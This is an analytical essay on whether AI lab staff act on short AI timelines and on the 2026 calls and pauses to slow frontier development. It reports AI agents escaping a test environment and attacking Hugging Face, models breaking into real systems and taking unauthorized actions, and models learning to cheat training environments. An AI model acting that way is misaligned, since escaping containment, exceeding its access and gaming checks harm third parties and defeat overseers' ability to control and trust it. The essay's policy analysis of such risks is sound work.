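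Coxon also tried to explain why his colleagues keep building something they think could kill them. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build it first. His account of OpenAI deserves more weight because he spent much longer there. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, similarly attributed the companies' conduct to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

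Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Stanciuc says the two men judged the same argument differently, and that Coxon was no longer willing to work under it while Hubinger still was. But Coxon's work also made models more capable, while Hubinger leads the research meant to make them safe, so Coxon could be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay even if their beliefs were identical.

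The danger is so large that almost any small effect on it could justify either choice. If Hubinger's research lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would save, on average, eight million of the world's eight billion people. If his presence helped Anthropic recruit people and win investors' trust, and this sped up the race enough to add 0.1 percentage points of risk, that would cancel out the benefit. His decision depends on which effect is bigger, and nobody knows how to measure them.

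Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic is weak evidence of what he believes, since a sceptic with his salary and shares would stay too. His public statement is stronger evidence, because he announced that Anthropic had no solution to a problem that might kill its customers when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Many companies would have punished an employee for that, although Anthropic's reputation for candour about risk gave him some protection. His position would be easier to test if he wrote down in advance what would persuade him to leave.

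### Which choices reach the news

Journalists are more likely to report a researcher's resignation than an increased pension contribution. Coxon's story was newsworthy because it involved human extinction, a famous company and lost shares. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) mentions earlier resignations over safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a list of resignations can't show how common they are. If 50 of the 1,300 people who signed in July later left over the danger, they would be less than 4% of the signatories. Technology companies often lose a larger share of their staff in an ordinary year.

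Fear seems to be much more common than quitting. VandeHei and Allen write that they heard growing alarm from dozens of people inside the companies over several months. Most of those people presumably kept their jobs. This fits Coxon's claim that they feel trapped in a race, but it also fits the view that good pay and interesting work outweigh sincere fear.

Some of the bias instead leads us to undercount the people who act on their timelines. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers discouraged people from explaining why they had left, so there may have been more early resignations over safety than we know about. People can also act on their beliefs unnoticed, by giving their money away, moving to a safety team or turning down a job at a lab. The stories about pensions and resignations show that some people make real sacrifices because of their timelines, but we can't use them to estimate how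 many.

### Share sales, pension records and vesting dates

Share sales could provide much better evidence. The terms Anthropic proposed on 10 November allowed staff, former staff and directors, excluding the founders, to sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Those shares would be worth $22 billion to $25 billion at the proposed price of $70 to $78 each. The terms capped early sales at 10% of the group's restricted shares and allowed more sales 27 to 76 days after the prospectus date. If that date fell in the week of 16 November, when EconoTimes expected trading to begin, the later sales could run from mid-December to early February.

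The total value of shares that employees sell reveals little about their AGI timelines. An employee with nearly all their wealth in one company should sell some shares whatever they believe about AI. Anthropic employees who expect AGI may hold their shares because they think it will make the company hugely profitable, or sell and spend the money because they think it will kill everyone. When OpenAI let staff sell up to about $10 billion of shares in October 2025, they sold $6.6 billion. They may have kept the rest because they expected the price to rise or because they already had enough cash.

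A useful study would ask employees for their AGI timelines and estimates of the danger before the first share sale, then track what they sold and what they did with the proceeds. Giving most of the money to urgent safety work would be stronger evidence of a short timeline than buying a house. US law requires directors and senior officers of listed companies, but not ordinary employees, to report their trades in company stock within two business days, so the study would need employees' consent.

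Outsiders could study lab employees' retirement saving without anyone's help, because large American employers file annual reports on their retirement plans that include total contributions and the number of participants. A researcher could compare the labs with other technology companies that pay similar salaries and match contributions at similar rates. If many lab employees thought they would never retire, more of them than employees elsewhere should stay out of the plan or save less than the legal limit. Even a clear difference could have other causes, since lab employees are young and many have valuable shares, but the comparison would be much better evidence than anecdotes.

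The most revealing detail about a resignation would be its timing relative to share vesting. If people who leave over safety tend to go just after a block of shares vests, they are probably weighing their fears against money. If they leave as often just before, as Coxon did, their fears probably outweigh the money. A lab's personnel department could check this in an afternoon, using start dates, vesting schedules, exit interviews and each person's next job. It would need to compare these resignations with those of people who left for other reasons, because nearly everyone has an incentive to wait for the next vesting date.

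## The calls to slow down in 2026 and what the labs then did

On 28 July 2026, Jacob Coxon and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the danger that AI will soon do AI research itself and improve faster than people can understand or control. "Pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting development. The statement cost Coxon much less than his resignation from Anthropic six weeks later, which meant giving up his shares. In the four months after the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work, so we can compare what their employees said with what the companies did.

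### The July statement

The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down now, nor did they say what should trigger a slowdown or promise to do anything themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He thought they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

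*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on GitHub, has 1,134 signatories from the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026). Of the first 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic employees made up 47% of these early signatories, although Google and Meta employ many times as many people. Worried researchers may prefer to work at Anthropic, but its staff also had less to fear from signing, because Dario Amodei and several other co-founders had signed too.

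OpenAI employees were also unlikely to risk their jobs by signing. Both companies endorsed the statement within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Even so, 267 of the first signatories, nearly a quarter, chose to stay anonymous.

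A statement that is easy to sign can still be useful if each lab would slow down only when it expected the others to do the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved.

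That week, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the letter of support, dated 24 July, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded them to sign. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model or slow its spread. OpenAI and Google could support open models weaker than their best ones without contradicting themselves, but strong open models would make the pace of AI development harder to control.

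### Calls before the attack, pauses after it

Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a way to slow AI development. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. The following week Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow the development of the most capable AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Neither company announced that it was slowing its own development. Anthropic argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards held.

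On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It had immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet, and it restored these tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

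*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, although the company later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The second reason came on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. Both reasons concerned what existing models had done or could do, not when AGI might arrive.

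The pause was narrow, and smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Many of those experiments may have been small, and some were probably about safety, but OpenAI would not have set a record if it had been holding back on everything.

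OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after concluding that the model might be dangerous. Five days later it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The two announcements show how little the pause interrupted OpenAI's work. Releasing Astra did not necessarily breach the company's policy, which allowed development to resume behind better safeguards, and Pachocki says that Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it.

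Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 31 August, after its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had stopped using higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that most of this training had resumed by then and that, of the two labs, "neither is stopping".

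Anthropic had taken some of the steps it described before anyone knew of the attack on Hugging Face. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them and its models were learning to cheat. It found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. These steps slowed Anthropic's own work, and no public scandal had forced them. But like the delays to Claude 3.7 and Mythos, they were meant to fix specific faults, and a company that expected AGI in 2060 would have needed to fix them too.

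Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", but each lab had decided for itself when to pause and resume.

### Two essays in September

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the release of Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also admitted that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out, was becoming less reliable. He probably meant this, because it was awkward for OpenAI to say about a product it had just launched.

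He gave the warning because internal results had made him strongly expect that the existing pace of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company gives lower priority to making its models better at mathematical research, for example, because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

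A short timeline clearly affects what OpenAI works on, and it also makes the company hurry. Pachocki says the current path leads to greatly accelerated research, but that this is not the right thing for researchers to do collectively. This is the logic of the racing model, in which a lab can want everyone to slow down and still go fast if the others don't. He also says advanced models may be needed to protect people against other AI, which he calls the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

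Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

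He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Now he thought that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its models and training, much like that of an employee. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess alignment.
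2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. It could still matter, because a lab has little reason to keep to a speed limit if it can't tell whether rivals are secretly breaking it. Johnson reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had let in staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

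In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Evaluators who earn much less than the company's staff will want to join the company, and those who earn as much may depend on its backers for their pay. These are good reasons to want a law, but METR's November report on Anthropic gave outsiders much more information about the speed of AI progress than they had before, so access can be useful even without legal force.

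### The 14-day wait and the six-week delay

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei proposed a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A lab that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

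Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and Amodei describes this and his other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The rule applies to any model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models do.

The company also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Separately, Anthropic had held back the general release of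 some new models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while testing it. Johnson's report treats the pretraining delay as a release delay, but the two were different measures.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building its models to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Moving people to safety work is one of the clearest things a lab should do if it has a short timeline and fears AI. The move is also a bigger commitment than OpenAI's Superalignment team of about 25, although Anthropic in 2026 is much larger than OpenAI was in 2023. The evaluators inside Anthropic could check in a year whether those people are still doing safety work.

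Anthropic had previously delayed only releases, and only over specific threats. This time it postponed training as a precaution, although it had no dangerous model. That is closer to acting on a forecast than anything else it had announced since 2022. Unlike Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, the delay has a list of tasks and a review date.

### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress, described in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, to estimate the effect. The group estimated the delay to the two milestones in its November forecasts: the superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians.

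| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

For the training delay Lifland gives one figure: it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. If each model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did, a lab that waits two weeks does only as much research with the old model as it would have done in one week with the new one, so it loses a week. If each new model speeds up research by just 10%, the lab loses 2 − 2/1.1, or 0.18 weeks, which is little more than a day. The wait therefore causes almost no delay while AI contributes little to research, and the most delay when AI is improving itself fastest. A lab that goes through several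 generations before the second milestone loses time at each one, which is probably why the estimated delay grows.

By contrast, the training delay happens once, and Lifland assumes that other research continues in the meantime. Researchers can keep improving the existing models and apply what they learn to the postponed run. Two to three days out of six weeks is about 6%. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

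The assumptions behind these estimates are generous. The 14-day figures depend on the lab keeping up the wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The figures for 60 to 90 days depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model. A rule that covers only "significantly" better models would have less effect, because a lab could make many improvements that each fall below the threshold. If only one lab waits, a rival may reach the milestone first.

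The medians also come from wide distributions, and METR's November findings had already surprised this group, so it isn't worth arguing over whether the training delay is two days or a week. But these uncertainties probably don't explain the much larger difference between a few weeks and a year.

In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two. If the estimates are right, a 14-day wait would add about four weeks, and the law he proposes would add less than half a year. He doesn't claim that these measures are enough, and he calls the voluntary ones first steps. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible within 6 to 12 months has little time for many small steps.

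The six-week delay can be expensive for Anthropic, which may have to keep selling an older model while customers try a rival's newer one. But it seems to do very little to change when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is what matters for the world.

### Self-interest, China and acting alone

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

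This objection is strong against the rules on testing, where Anthropic has a head start. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would most hurt the lab whose new models speed up research the most. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted convenient regulation would ask for the opposite. Still, slowing every lab down would tend to preserve their current ranking, which benefits whichever lab is ahead.

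OpenAI's lobbying is less consistent with its public statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and a critic of the labs, said in September that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Later that week Altman promised to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI could reasonably prefer one national rule to many state rules. But the promise hardly ties its hands, in CSET's terms, because the company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes, which it couldn't do if the law required access.

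Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory that rivals copy a careful leader. He argues that rivals also copy the leader's speed, and he finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" even if everyone adopts them. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him, and the company withdrew a more precise promise in February.

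US officials worry that a pause would help China. In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued that the United States could not pause because China would carry on. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to slow them by restricting sales of advanced chips. According to Parekh, he thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese labs did not wait, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months from his proposed law would use up between 29% and 83% of that lead. Lifland wants a delay of many years, which is several times longer than the lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

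Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. The United States can slow down alone if a few extra months of careful work are enough to make AI safe. But if the work takes a decade, slowing down alone would let China build dangerous AI first, so only an agreement would help.

The labs usually reply that no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote instead in his comment on the July statement that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". The events of the summer and autumn support Gao's version. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, and neither seems to have lost its place among the leaders. Investors did not punish Anthropic for postponing its next model either. A lab can therefore slow down by weeks on its own, though the labs may be right that it can't do so by a year.

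Amodei's two waiting periods give a rough idea of how much competition matters. He recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 for Anthropic. If he thinks safety requires the longer period, having to act alone cut it by about four fifths. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a company might start with a short version of any new rule.

### Forecasts, the attack or the government

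The labs' forecasts were enough to prompt the calls to slow down, even without the attack on Hugging Face. Both labs called for a coordinated way to slow down in June, before the attack, and gave the approach of self-improving AI as their reason. The July statement makes the same argument about automated research and does not mention the attack.

They were not enough to make the labs pause training. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked another company, and Anthropic paused after its models broke into real systems. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the statement, but wished the labs would act next time before "any absurd loss of control events". Amodei gives both the faster progress and the attack as reasons for his September essay, and he may not know which mattered more.

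The November training delay is better evidence that forecasts influence labs' decisions. Amodei said that no incident caused it, though over the preceding weekend people in the industry had spread unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. He was also under pressure from former allies. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon was among the speakers. Anthropic depends on worried researchers to build its models, so it has a practical reason to answer such criticism regardless of its chief executive's forecasts.

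Government pressure also explains some of the year's delays. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. We shouldn't count these delays as restraint by the labs. They show that the US government could already hold up a release within weeks. But it had no comparable way to control what a lab does with a model internally, which was what worried the signatories of the July statement.

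### What rivals have matched

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company sells computing capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". Parekh lists Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who also agreed, while Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all of them, disagreed. The White House later recommended similar evaluators for the whole industry.

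The calls to slow down have so far won more agreement than action. OpenAI has matched the promise on evaluators and had already paused some training on its own. Google's head of AI safety and alignment and Meta's chief scientist both signed the July statement, but neither company seems to have announced a pause in training, and none of Anthropic's rivals seems to have adopted a waiting period. The rivals had only days to respond to the November essay before this was written, so their silence about the waiting period means little yet, but they have had since September to respond to the idea of slowing down.

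Amodei tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which of its practices persuaded them, so that other labs will copy those practices. This may work for evaluators, which cost little and reassure recruits. It will be harder to spread the waiting period this way, because a lab that adopts it gives up research time while its competitors can use their newest models from the first day.
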